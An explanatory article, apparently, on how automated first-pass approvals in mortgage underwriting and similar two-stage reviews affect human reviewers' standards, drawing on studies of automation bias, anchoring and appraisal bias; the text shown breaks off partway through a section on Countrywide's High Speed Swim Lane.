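# How automated first-pass approvals change the standards of human reviewers

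## Two-stage review and how mortgage lenders came to use it

In two-stage review, software evaluates a case before a person does. A bank may run a loan application through a scoring program before an underwriter signs it. An insurer may do the same with a claim, or a software company with a change to its code. If the program finds the case acceptable, its verdict is called a first-pass approval. The person who then reviews the case is called the downstream reviewer and nominally makes the final decision.

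Two-stage review is meant to save labour while keeping human judgement. Whether it does both depends on how reviewers treat cases that a program has already approved. They may be swayed by the approval, or find a refusal awkward to defend. They may pay less attention after a long run of correct approvals. Or they may be right to spend less time on cases that a good program has approved. Each of these would lead to shorter reviews and fewer refusals, so telling them apart takes care. American mortgage lending is a useful case to study because lenders there moved from manual to two-stage review in about a decade, on a very large number of loans.

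### The steps, and what a "standard" consists of

Staff enter an applicant's details into a program, which compares them with a set of rules or a statistical model and returns a verdict, often a single word. In the fullest version of human review, a person examines every case with the verdict on the screen, then signs it off or rejects it. In a lighter version, the program's approval settles the merits, and the person only clears a list of conditions, such as proof that the applicant earns what the form states. Some firms accept approvals without human review and give people only the cases that the program referred. Others audit a sample of finished files. These differences matter here because a reviewer who sees only referred cases has no approvals to defer to.

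The reviewer's "standard" also has three parts. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell defective cases from sound ones. The decision threshold is how much evidence of a defect the reviewer needs before rejecting a case. Effort is the time and checking the reviewer puts into the decision, such as opening documents, telephoning employers and redoing calculations. Each can change without the others. An underwriter who learns that refusals bring complaints may raise the threshold while still detecting defects just as well. A tired underwriter may reject as many files as before but make more mistakes about which to reject. Effort can fall without harm if the dropped checks never caught anything.

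### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 cases arrive and 100 of them are defective. The machine passes 810 of the 900 sound cases and 10 of the 100 defective ones, and refers the rest.

| | Sound | Defective | Total | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Machine approves | 810 | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Machine refers | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |

The base rate, meaning the share of defective cases at a given stage, has fallen from 10% to about 1.2% among the approved files. A reviewer who still catches 80% of defects stops eight of the ten defective files, while a reviewer who catches 30% stops three. Their miss rates of 20% and 70% reflect a large difference in the quality of human review, but a manager who looks only at the files that pass will hardly notice it, since more than 99% of those files are sound with either reviewer.

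The drop from 80% to 30% could reflect a higher threshold for rejection or lower sensitivity to defects. The number of sound cases the reviewer rejects helps distinguish the two. Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them, or 81 of the 810. If the other reviewer is equally sensitive and has only raised the threshold, wrongful rejections should also fall sharply. They would fall to about three in the usual statistical model, where the suspicion aroused by sound and defective cases follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the reviewer still rejects 81 sound cases while catching only three defects, a higher threshold does not explain the drop, and the reviewer has lost sensitivity.

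The base rate of defects also affects how much evidence a reviewer needs to reject a file. Suppose a reviewer rejects a file whenever a defect is more likely than not. Before the machine sorts the files, the odds are nine to one that a file is sound, so the reviewer needs evidence more than nine times as common in defective files as in sound ones. After a first-pass approval, the odds are 81 to one, so the evidence must be more than 81 times as common. If an unsorted file contains an unexplained bank deposit, which is ten times as common in defective files, the chance of a defect rises to 53% and the reviewer rejects the file. The same deposit raises the chance to only 11% in an approved file, so the reviewer signs it.

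No one in this example has become careless. But the calculation assumes that the deposit is as informative in approved files as in other files, and that a missed defect costs the lender no more than a wrongful refusal. A lender that would lose far more on a bad loan than on a lost customer should reject files at a much lower probability of a defect, perhaps well below 11%.

### Cases that are hard for both stages

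Reviewers can also miss a large share of the defects in machine-approved files when the approval does not influence their judgment. Suppose 80 of the 100 defects in the example are obvious and 20 are well hidden. A reviewer working alone catches 76 of the obvious ones and four of the hidden ones, for a catch rate of 80%. If ten defects get past the machine and all of them are hidden, the same reviewer, still catching one hidden defect in five, will find two and miss eight. The catch rate falls to 20% whether or not the reviewer sees the machine's verdict. To show that reviewers defer to the machine, researchers have to give comparable reviewers the same files with and without the approval and compare the results.

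Wrong data in mortgage files are an obvious source of such shared difficulty. The Credit Slips blog post *Automated Underwriting* points out that a system's recommendation is invalid when the data behind it are wrong, whether because an underwriter ignored red flags, failed to verify a figure or was deceived by fraud. A well-forged pay slip can get past both stages because the underwriter believes it and the program scores a number copied from it.

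A low override rate also proves little. An override is a human decision that departs from the automated verdict. In the example, a perfect reviewer would override ten of the 820 approvals, or 1.2%, which is only slightly more than the 0% of a reviewer who signed everything.

GE Capital's mortgage insurance company used two-stage review with an advisory program called GENIUS. The program gave one of four recommendations (approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline), and the underwriter saw the recommendation and the reasons for it on the first screen of the file. The underwriter still decided every case. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) reports that underwriters agreed with 98% of the "approve" recommendations in the first month, when many of them doubted that a program could understand the subtleties of their work. After two years and some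 800,000 applications, they relied on it heavily, and agreement with approvals was still 98%. Because the rate was the same in both periods, it doesn't show when underwriters were checking the program's approvals.

The agreement also has more ordinary explanations. The developers had trained GENIUS on an expert underwriter's example decisions, so if the training worked, the program ought to have agreed with human underwriters. The way the company measured agreement also mattered. Golibersuch and colleagues explain that the program ran about two and a half times per file, because underwriters corrected errors or added documents and then obtained a new recommendation, and that the company compared the final decision with the latest one. An underwriter who found and corrected a false income figure and saw "approve" change to "decline" would have been counted as agreeing with the program. The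 override rate could therefore miss some of the most valuable human checking.

### From cutoff rules to default statistics

Before 1990, lenders judged credit risk by hand, largely following the guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and set the standards for the loans they buy. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) describes loan officers applying "knockout" rules, which set maximum values for measures such as the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the house's price) and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income). The maximum debt-to-income ratio was usually 36%, with some discretion.

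Underwriters needed skill mainly for applications that narrowly missed a requirement, since those that met every requirement were easy to decide. They had to judge whether a large down payment or a spotless credit record made up for the shortfall, and they learned to do so from older colleagues over years. But mortgage defaults are rare, and Foote and colleagues note that an individual underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how the risks traded off. Underwriters therefore had little feedback on the standards that automation later replaced.

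Lenders turned to computers mostly because they were short of staff. When interest rates fell, homeowners rushed to refinance, and lenders had to find underwriters quickly. Countrywide, a large independent mortgage company, began work in 1991 on a system named CLUES, mainly to handle more loans per employee. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, note that the developers of CLUES derived its rules by observing expert underwriters and did not set out to change lending standards.

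CLUES took selected facts from the application, the credit report and the property appraisal, and either approved the loan or sent it to a human underwriter. According to its builders, Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995), in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, an approved loan went straight to funding without further review. Human underwriters therefore judged only the loans that CLUES did not approve. The system had been running since February 1993 and was processing more than 8,500 loans a month in over 300 branches.

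A program that imitates underwriters can judge loans no better than they do. By 1995, according to an industry professional whom Foote and colleagues quote, the accuracy of such programs was in serious doubt, because developers had copied manual underwriting without much thought about whether its reasoning was sound. A program that has learned from underwriters will also tend to miss what they miss, so a second review by a human will add less than one might hope.

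Freddie Mac instead used records of past loans, including which borrowers had stopped paying, to estimate which facts on an application predicted default. Credit scores were a strong predictor. In Freddie Mac's modelling, borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. The size of the down payment also mattered, but the debt-to-income ratio mattered surprisingly little. Foote and colleagues' explanation is that defaults typically follow a shock such as the loss of a job, and a household with no income cannot pay its mortgage however low the ratio was when it signed.

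One of Freddie Mac's paper scorecards, the Gold Measure Worksheet, shows how such a model lets strengths in an application offset weaknesses. It assigned risk units to each feature of an application and suggested acceptance if the total was 15 or lower. Foote and colleagues apply it to hypothetical borrowers. One puts 10% down and has debt payments above 50.5% of income, which adds 30 units, but a credit score over 790 subtracts 16, so the application passes with 14. Another also puts 10% down and has debt payments below 32.6% of income, which adds no units, but a credit score of 640 adds 17, so the application fails. A 36% ceiling on the debt-to-income ratio, used alone, would have rejected the first borrower and accepted the second.

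Loan Prospector, Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, put this statistical approach into software. Freddie Mac began a pilot in early 1994 and released the system publicly in 1995. In Freddie Mac's own comparisons, the models predicted default much better than human underwriters did, and the system also accepted larger debts relative to income than the manual guidelines had. Because its exact weights were secret, underwriters who had checked the facts that went in still could not trace how the system got from them to an "accept".

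Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter came out at about the same time. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude from accounts of the period that its early versions mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, and that it began to apply rules very similar to Loan Prospector's around 1997. *Desktop Underwriter*, by the system's developers, describes a system that applied both heuristics and statistics and gave separate recommendations on credit and on eligibility. An approval from the early Desktop Underwriter meant that a file met rules the underwriter already knew, whereas an "accept" from Loan Prospector carried information that no underwriter could have worked out from the guidelines, which gave underwriters a better reason to go along with it.

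### What "accept" and "caution" meant

Loan Prospector rated most conventional loans (those without federal insurance or a federal guarantee) either "accept" or "caution". "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis of its own. A loan rated "caution" could still qualify, but only after an underwriter at the lender had reviewed it manually. For government-backed loans, the second rating was called "refer" and had much the same consequence. Some lenders told the trade press that they ran every application through one of the systems and manually underwrote those it had not accepted.

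Later, some loans that had once called for an underwriter's judgement could go ahead on more expensive terms. A study for HUD, the federal housing department, describes a Fannie Mae programme that let lenders approve borrowers whom Desktop Underwriter would formerly have put in the milder grades of "Refer with Caution", in return for a higher fee or a price adjustment. Freddie Mac offered something similar for some of its "caution" loans.

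After an "accept", staff still had a good deal of work to do, but little of it involved judging credit. They had to gather the documents and check that they supported the figures in the system. Bynum's (1995) account of the mortgage pipeline lists gathering and validating documents as a separate step. Desktop Underwriter's findings report set out tasks for the lender to complete before closing, and a later edition of the lender's guide, Fannie Mae's *DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2016), warned that the recommended documentation "may not be adequate for every borrower and every situation". This leaves the lender responsible and means staff have to notice when the recommended documents are not enough, which is harder than ticking off a list.

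*The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), a study for the regulator that then oversaw Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reported that both companies had modified their automated underwriting systems to allow streamlined documentation for low-risk borrowers. Where a computer model could value the property, a drive-by inspection often replaced a full appraisal. Lenders' auditors, meanwhile, could review files with low scores more thoroughly.

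So company policy caused part of the fall in effort on accepted loans, and that part is not evidence of reviewers' frame of mind. The policy may still have lowered sensitivity. A reviewer with fewer documents has fewer chances to spot inconsistencies between them, and if auditors concentrate on low-scoring files, they are less likely to find errors in high-scoring ones.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of the automated systems with similar lenders and found that the time from application to closing on home purchases fell by only three to four days. Denials sped up more, by about 11 days among Loan Prospector's early users and six among Desktop Underwriter's. The small gain on approved loans is consistent with people still having to collect papers, but it is weak evidence of that because buyers and sellers often choose a closing date to suit their move.

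### How the systems spread

Adoption was slow at first. A Loan Prospector approval cost roughly $400 in November 1995, plus the cost of equipment and training, and the systems did not connect well with lenders' other software. "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective," a representative of one lender, InterFirst, told a trade publication. Freddie Mac would not accept a decision from Desktop Underwriter, nor would Fannie Mae accept one from Loan Prospector, so a lender that wanted to compare offers had to pay for both. Most early adopters chose the system of the company that already bought most of their loans.

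In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Usage rose sharply during the refinancing boom of 1998, because lenders would otherwise have had to hire underwriters in a hurry again. By 2000 each company's own system had processed 56% of the loans it bought, and in 2001 the shares were 59% at Fannie Mae and 62% at Freddie Mac. The 1997 figure is a share of eligible loans and the later ones are shares of purchases, but the growth is far too large for that difference to explain.

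Usage then levelled off at around 60%, well short of the 80 to 85% that Freddie Mac had projected. Some of the other 40% also went through automated systems, because both companies had agreed to buy loans that certain large lenders approved with systems of their own. Pafenberg cites an industry survey for 2002 in which more than 90% of the largest lenders had some automated underwriting system and an estimated three-quarters of all new mortgages passed through one; *Automated Underwriting* puts the share of mortgages at about two-thirds. Countrywide's CLUES was still in use at 13% of the lenders in the survey.

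## The view that an approval anchors the reviewer

Once most mortgage applications went through an automated system, underwriters often knew the program's verdict before they read the file. On the anchoring view, knowing the verdict is enough to change an underwriter's conclusion, even if the underwriter isn't tired and no manager complains about refusals. Someone who would have rejected a file without seeing the verdict approves it when "accept" appears at the top of the screen.

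The evidence for this view comes mostly from experiments in which people gain nothing by agreeing with a machine. For example, a pathologist estimating cell counts in an online study faces no pressure from customers or an employer. If a displayed answer still changes the pathologist's estimate, such pressure can't be the only reason that reviewers go along with approvals.

A reviewer who agrees with a program's wrong verdict isn't necessarily anchored by it, since the reviewer may have good reason to trust a program that is usually right. Experiments test the view better when participants have enough evidence to settle the question themselves, or when different participants see the same answer under different labels.

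### How a verdict could change a judgement

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number draws people's later estimates towards it, an effect they called anchoring. In their account, people start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. On this view, an underwriter who sees an automated approval starts from the impression that the loan is sound. Finding an unexplained bank deposit lowers the underwriter's opinion of the loan, but not enough to reject it. The approval has made the underwriter require stronger evidence to reject a loan, without reducing their ability to tell sound loans from unsound ones.

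A verdict can also affect which evidence the reviewer collects. An underwriter who has seen "accept" may look for reasons the program was right, read the borrower's letter about the deposit and never telephone the employer. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It lowers sensitivity because the reviewer never sees the facts that would distinguish a bad file from a good one.

People can keep believing a classification after seeing evidence against it. Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors saw an AI's classification of how sensitive patients were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients healed just as often without the treatment as with it, and the doctors did not notice. This result is consistent with confirmation bias, although people also overrate useless treatments when no AI is involved.

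The remaining possibility is deference to authority, in which the reviewer finds and understands the contrary evidence but assumes that the program is more likely to be right. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) suggests that people treat computers as authority figures, partly because they think computers are smarter than they are, and that a pilot who disagrees with a computer may suspect a gap in his or her own knowledge before suspecting a fault in the computer. Mortgage underwriters had some reason to think this way about Loan Prospector, because its weights were secret and they could always suppose that the model had already accounted for whatever was bothering them.

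Experiments can separate deference from insufficient adjustment by varying who gave the verdict, because only deference should depend on the source. An underwriter who learns that "accept" came from a careless trainee has no reason to defer to it, but could still adjust too little after seeing it.

Researchers use "automation bias" to mean the tendency to rely on automated output instead of one's own checking, whatever the mechanism. They usually measure it through commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem that the automation did not flag. Signing a bad loan that a program has approved has elements of both, because the underwriter follows a wrong "accept" and misses a defect that the program did not flag.

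### The cockpit experiments of the 1990s

The founding experiments are old and used crude machines. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best known in 1999, and Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

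Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. The 65% has no comparison group, since students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The difference between 41% and 3% is more relevant to two-stage review, where the danger is that a reviewer will overlook what the program overlooked.

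The students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't explain these errors. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was right about 94% of the time. Relying on it was also a fairly good strategy. The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events while steering the whole time, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They may have spent their attention where the aid could not help.

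Follow-up studies support the same conclusion. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a flight in which the computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the reliability of the computer and the gauges. On average, they did not favour the computer and chose the more reliable source. Another 69 students, given a similar story about a car's onboard computer, also showed no overall preference. Skitka concluded that people in the flying task had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, rather than because they had checked and discounted them. This is evidence against deference to authority, and it suggests that the errors were more a lapse of attention than a change of judgement. However, the choices were hypothetical, and the students did not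 have to make them within seconds while steering.

Aviation Today describes a simulator test in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They did so even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

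In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant benefit from telling them that they must verify the aid's directives, or from adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. Teaching them about the errors made no difference to omissions.

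In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review of medical studies on automation bias. They proposed a stricter measure of the bias, which counts only cases where a clinician first judges correctly alone and then switches to a wrong answer after bad advice. This excludes errors the clinician would have made anyway. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), such switches occurred in 6% to 11% of consultations in the reviewed studies.

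### Pathologists and a second opinion

Rosbach and colleagues applied Goddard's measure to pathology and tried to separate what it measures from anchoring. Their 28 participants, nearly all practising pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation when a sample contains too few tumour cells. After at least two weeks, the participants judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. These estimates came from a real AI and were accurate on about half of the images and often far from correct on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

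To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing, as the true value. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI's estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. The AI therefore caused slightly more errors about the 25% mark than it corrected, though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

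The 7% is a share of all the judgements, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. Neither could produce this kind of error, so the rate must have been higher among the cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

For anchoring, the researchers asked how far each final estimate had moved towards the AI's. A common measure is the weight of advice:

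weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the AI's figure, which gives the AI a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means the pathologist adopted its figure completely. Rosbach and colleagues estimated the weights by regression and got 0.44 for the AI's figure and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier one. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. The countdown didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but the wrong answers were off by 28 percentage points on average instead of 19.

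A weight of 0.44 is not obviously a bias. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best guess is their average, which gives each a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts gave the advice more weight than most people do, and may have been right to do so.

A more troubling result is that experts still gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. They could evidently recognise a poor estimate to some extent, but they did not disregard it. Even this result calls for some caution, because no group made a second estimate without the AI. A second look at an image would bring many estimates nearer to the truth, and often nearer to the AI's figure as well, even if the expert never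 saw it. This could explain part of the 0.74, but it is a less convincing explanation of the 0.30.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This may have protected them from bad advice, but they would also have benefited less from good advice.

### Verdicts in words

The experiments in *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a preprint from Utrecht University, come closer to two-stage review because they used verdicts rather than percentages. Participants screened abstracts of scientific papers, as researchers do when choosing studies for a systematic review. Some saw AI recommendations, some saw AI disapprovals, and the rest saw no AI input. Each participant also judged some abstracts labeled with a prestigious journal, some with a lesser journal and some with no journal. The researchers registered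 their plans in advance and tested 977 people across three groups, which were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals.

The AI's appraisals shifted decisions strongly in all three groups. Because some participants saw no appraisal, this is better evidence that the verdict itself changes what people decide than the pathology study is. Journal prestige had little effect, except that people wrongly included more irrelevant abstracts when the abstracts carried a prestigious journal's name.

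Participants may have followed the AI because it was their only relevant advice, rather than because people defer to AI more than to other authorities. The AI's recommendation was about whether a paper fit the subject of the review, and a journal's name has little to do with that. A fairer comparison would be to give everyone the same advice and change only the adviser's name.

### Machines or any first answer?

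Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made that comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's five-answer exercise and a list marking each answer as correct or incorrect. The exercise already had a score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the exercise deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct and the exercise deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the score and the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then entered a score.

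The teachers could work out the right score from the list alone, so they didn't have to trust the 5. They also had nothing to gain by agreeing with it. The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's score and the deserved one. The gap would be 0 for a teacher who went by the list and 3 for one who left the 5 unchanged.

| Score shown | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
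|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the scores were harsh, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. The label made no significant difference when the scores were lenient.

So people yield somewhat more to a machine, at least when it is strict, but the label accounts for a small part of the errors in the table. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.38 points from the right answer, nearly half of the original three-point error. The AI label added a few tenths of a point to that.

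Much of the remaining gap could come from anchoring that any first answer would cause, and Goulas and colleagues describe the teachers as anchoring strongly on the score they saw. The study can't show how much of the gap this explains, because every teacher saw a score. Some might have given the weak exercise more than 2 out of kindness even without seeing one. In their comments, teachers said a grade should reflect illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances. A group that marked the exercises from scratch would have shown how much seeing the 5 changed teachers' marks.

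The lenient scores are the better parallel to a first-pass approval, since in both cases the machine's assessment is too generous. On this evidence, coming from a machine does not make a wrong approval harder to overturn. This finding is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the label's effect on lenient scores runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could be as large as the one on harsh scores. However, when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, they found that the AI label mattered significantly more for harsh scores.

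Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the three researchers, explains the difference in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." In the statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the marker's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. But teachers gave these ratings after entering their own scores, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. They also rated human markers as more able than the AI on average, even when the scores were harsh, which counts against the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

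The teachers' deference does not seem to come from ignorance of the subject or unfamiliarity with computers. It was clearest among those with postgraduate degrees, those under 51 and those who felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. Wrong AI ratings have also misled specialists in other fields, including radiologists reading mammograms.

### Appraisers who know the price

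In mortgage lending, the closest evidence concerns property appraisers, who estimate what a house would sell for so that the lender knows what its collateral is worth. For a purchase loan, the appraiser normally knows the price that the buyer and seller have agreed on. Two people negotiated this anchor, so it was not automated, but it resembles an approval in one way, because the appraiser can see from it which valuation would let the loan go ahead.

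Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, identified 8,533 homes that appraisers had valued twice within six months, first without a contract price and then with one. Fannie Mae owned the homes after foreclosure and had hired an appraiser before listing them. Once a buyer had agreed a price and applied for a mortgage, the lender needed another appraisal. Nobody altered the homes between the two appraisals.

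Appraisers who knew the contract price gave valuations 5.7% higher than those made before there was a contract, or 4.2% higher after an adjustment for rising local prices. Their valuations matched the price exactly in 19.2% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the earlier appraisals. In the published version of the paper, Eriksen and colleagues put the difference in value at 4.2% to 8.3%, and report that appraisers who knew the price were more than twice as likely to value the property at or above it.

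Appraisers have to write down how they arrived at a value, so it is possible to see where the price had its effect. They choose recent sales of similar homes, adjust each sale price for differences from the home in question, and then decide how much weight each sale should have. Eriksen and colleagues found differences at every step:

- Among appraisers who did not know the price, the comparable sales averaged more than the eventual price in 68% of cases. Among those who knew it, the figure was 82%.
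- Many of the foreclosed homes were among the cheapest in their neighbourhoods, so fair adjustments should have brought the comparable values down. In the appraisals made without a price they did, and the share averaging above the price fell to 44%. In the others it stayed at 82%.
- When the adjusted sales averaged less than the known price, appraisers nearly always gave extra weight to the more expensive ones. When the average already reached the price, they rarely did.

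Suppose the agreed price is $200,000 and three comparable sales come to $192,000, $196,000 and $206,000 after adjustment. Their average is $198,000, which is $2,000 below the agreed price. If the appraiser gives half of the weight to the most expensive sale and a quarter to each of the others, the value is exactly $200,000. An appraiser could defend each of these weights by itself and choose them without any sense of cheating, which is how confirmation bias is supposed to work.

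Appraisers had plenty of room for such choices. Two appraisers of the same unaltered home agreed on its quality grade only 60% of the time and on its condition only 56% of the time. An underwriter deciding whether a borrower's income is stable has similar room for judgment, and much more than a teacher with an answer key.

But the appraisers also had reasons to avoid valuing a home below the agreed price. A low valuation can force the buyer to find more cash, reopen the negotiations or end the sale. Until 2009 lenders could choose their appraisers directly, and some appraisers lost work after reporting low values. Reforms that year barred lenders from influencing appraisals. The repeat appraisals date from 2012 to 2015, so the reforms had not removed the effect, though an appraiser might still have wanted to please everyone involved in the sale. The appraisals also differed in purpose, as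 well as in whether the appraiser knew the price. Fannie Mae had ordered one to help it sell the home, and the buyer's lender had ordered the other to support a loan.

The pattern in the weights also looks more like pressure than pure anchoring. An anchor should pull high valuations down as well as low ones up, and it should do so gradually. These appraisers changed their behaviour abruptly at the price itself, and about 93% of their final valuations were at or above it, which is how people behave when they are trying to meet a minimum.

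Two further studies strengthen the case for pressure. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2019) found in *The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* that appraisers were more likely to bias valuations when they often worked with the loan officer or estate agent involved. If anchoring were the cause, the contract price should affect an appraiser equally whoever the loan officer is. *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* presents evidence that some appraisers described the same comparable home differently in different reports, understating its features when that would help another home reach its contract price. This misreporting looks intentional, and unconscious anchoring does not require intent.

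Lenders' influence could therefore explain some, perhaps much, of the 4.2%. The repeat appraisals show convincingly that a known answer can shape how a professional gathers and weighs evidence, but they can't show that it would do so if nobody cared about the result.

### What should happen if reviewers judge first

If seeing the approval is what changes the reviewer's judgement, hiding it until the reviewer has recorded a decision should remove the effect. In the earlier example, the reviewer's catch rate on approved files, which had dropped from 80% to 30%, should return to 80%. Reviewers who decide before seeing the verdict should miss no more defects than reviewers who never see it, as long as both groups review the same files. Reviewers would still miss defects that are hard for anyone to find.

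To test this properly, a lender would have to mix approved files with referred ones, because an underwriter who receives only approved files knows the verdict on each, even if the screen hides it.

Other explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when underwriters can't see the program's approvals. An underwriter who fears complaints about refusals may keep approving doubtful files if a manager will later compare each refusal with the program's verdict. One who had been using the approvals sensibly would lose useful information and reject more sound borrowers.

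The timing of the verdict also matters. Confirmation bias can affect the search for evidence only if the reviewer knows the verdict while reading the file, so a verdict that arrives afterwards should cause little of it. But a reviewer can defer to authority whenever the verdict appears. The pathologists had all recorded their own estimates before they saw the AI's, and in 38 cases they still replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The prediction therefore applies to the decision a reviewer records before seeing the verdict, and a reviewer who can change that decision afterwards may still defer.

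## The view that an approval makes refusal costly

An underwriter can sign a loan while still doubting it. Anchoring would change what the underwriter believes about the loan, whereas pressure changes what the underwriter stands to lose by acting on a doubt. Signing a loan that the program has approved takes a moment and needs no explanation. Refusing it takes longer, because the underwriter has to say what is wrong, probably in writing and perhaps to a manager with a monthly target, while the loan officer and the customer wait. If the refusal proves mistaken, the underwriter has turned away a sound borrower whom the program correctly approved. If the underwriter signs and the loan goes bad, some of the blame falls on the program.

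The property appraisers who seldom valued a home below its contract price seem to have felt a similar pressure, even though no automated system was involved. A first-pass approval may add to that pressure, because a reviewer who refuses is then disagreeing with the company's own system as well as disappointing a customer.

### How the costs change a decision

Suppose that refusing a loan normally costs an underwriter $5 worth of time and trouble, but that refusing one the program has approved costs $20, because it takes a memo and an argument. Signing a defective loan costs the underwriter $200 in lost pay, but the company traces only a quarter of defects back to the person who signed. The expected cost of signing a defective loan is therefore $50. An underwriter who cared only about these sums would refuse a loan when

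chance of a defect × $50 > cost of refusing

The underwriter would refuse an ordinary loan once the chance of a defect passed 10%, but an approved loan only once it passed 40%. In the earlier example, an unexplained bank deposit raised the chance of a defect in an approved file to 11%. An underwriter would refuse that file if refusing cost $5 but sign it if refusing cost $20, even though the risk is the same. If the company stops docking pay for defects, the left side of the formula falls to zero and the underwriter has no financial reason to refuse any loan.

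The pressure to approve affects reviewers' effort as well as their decision threshold. An underwriter who will sign regardless of the findings gains nothing by calling the borrower's employer. Pressure can therefore lower sensitivity too, and an observer may be unable to distinguish the result from the effects of anchoring or fatigue.

To distinguish pressure to approve from a change in standards, researchers could ask underwriters for a confidential opinion of each loan. If underwriters feel pressure, they should privately doubt some of the loans they sign. Researchers could also change the pay or paperwork without changing the automated screen. This should change the number of refusals if underwriters approve loans to avoid the consequences of refusing.

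### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

The most detailed example of these incentives comes from Countrywide, the lender whose CLUES program imitated expert underwriters. In the mid-1990s, loans that CLUES approved went straight to funding. By 2007, though, underwriters at one division, Full Spectrum Lending, were reviewing them before funding. Full Spectrum had specialised in subprime loans, which carry a higher credit risk. When the subprime market collapsed that year, Countrywide switched the division to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In August 2007 the division introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane, or HSSL, also known as "the Hustle".

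Most of what outsiders know about HSSL comes from a civil fraud case that the government won before a jury in 2013 and lost on appeal in 2016. The fullest account is the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), which gives the government's side. Bank of America, which had taken over Countrywide, disputed much of it.

According to the brief, the new process changed who did the work after CLUES returned an "accept", meaning the credit risk was acceptable subject to certain conditions.

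| Step | Before HSSL | Under HSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the borrower's details in CLUES | Loan processor | Loan processor |
| Validate those details after an "accept" | Underwriter | The same loan processor |
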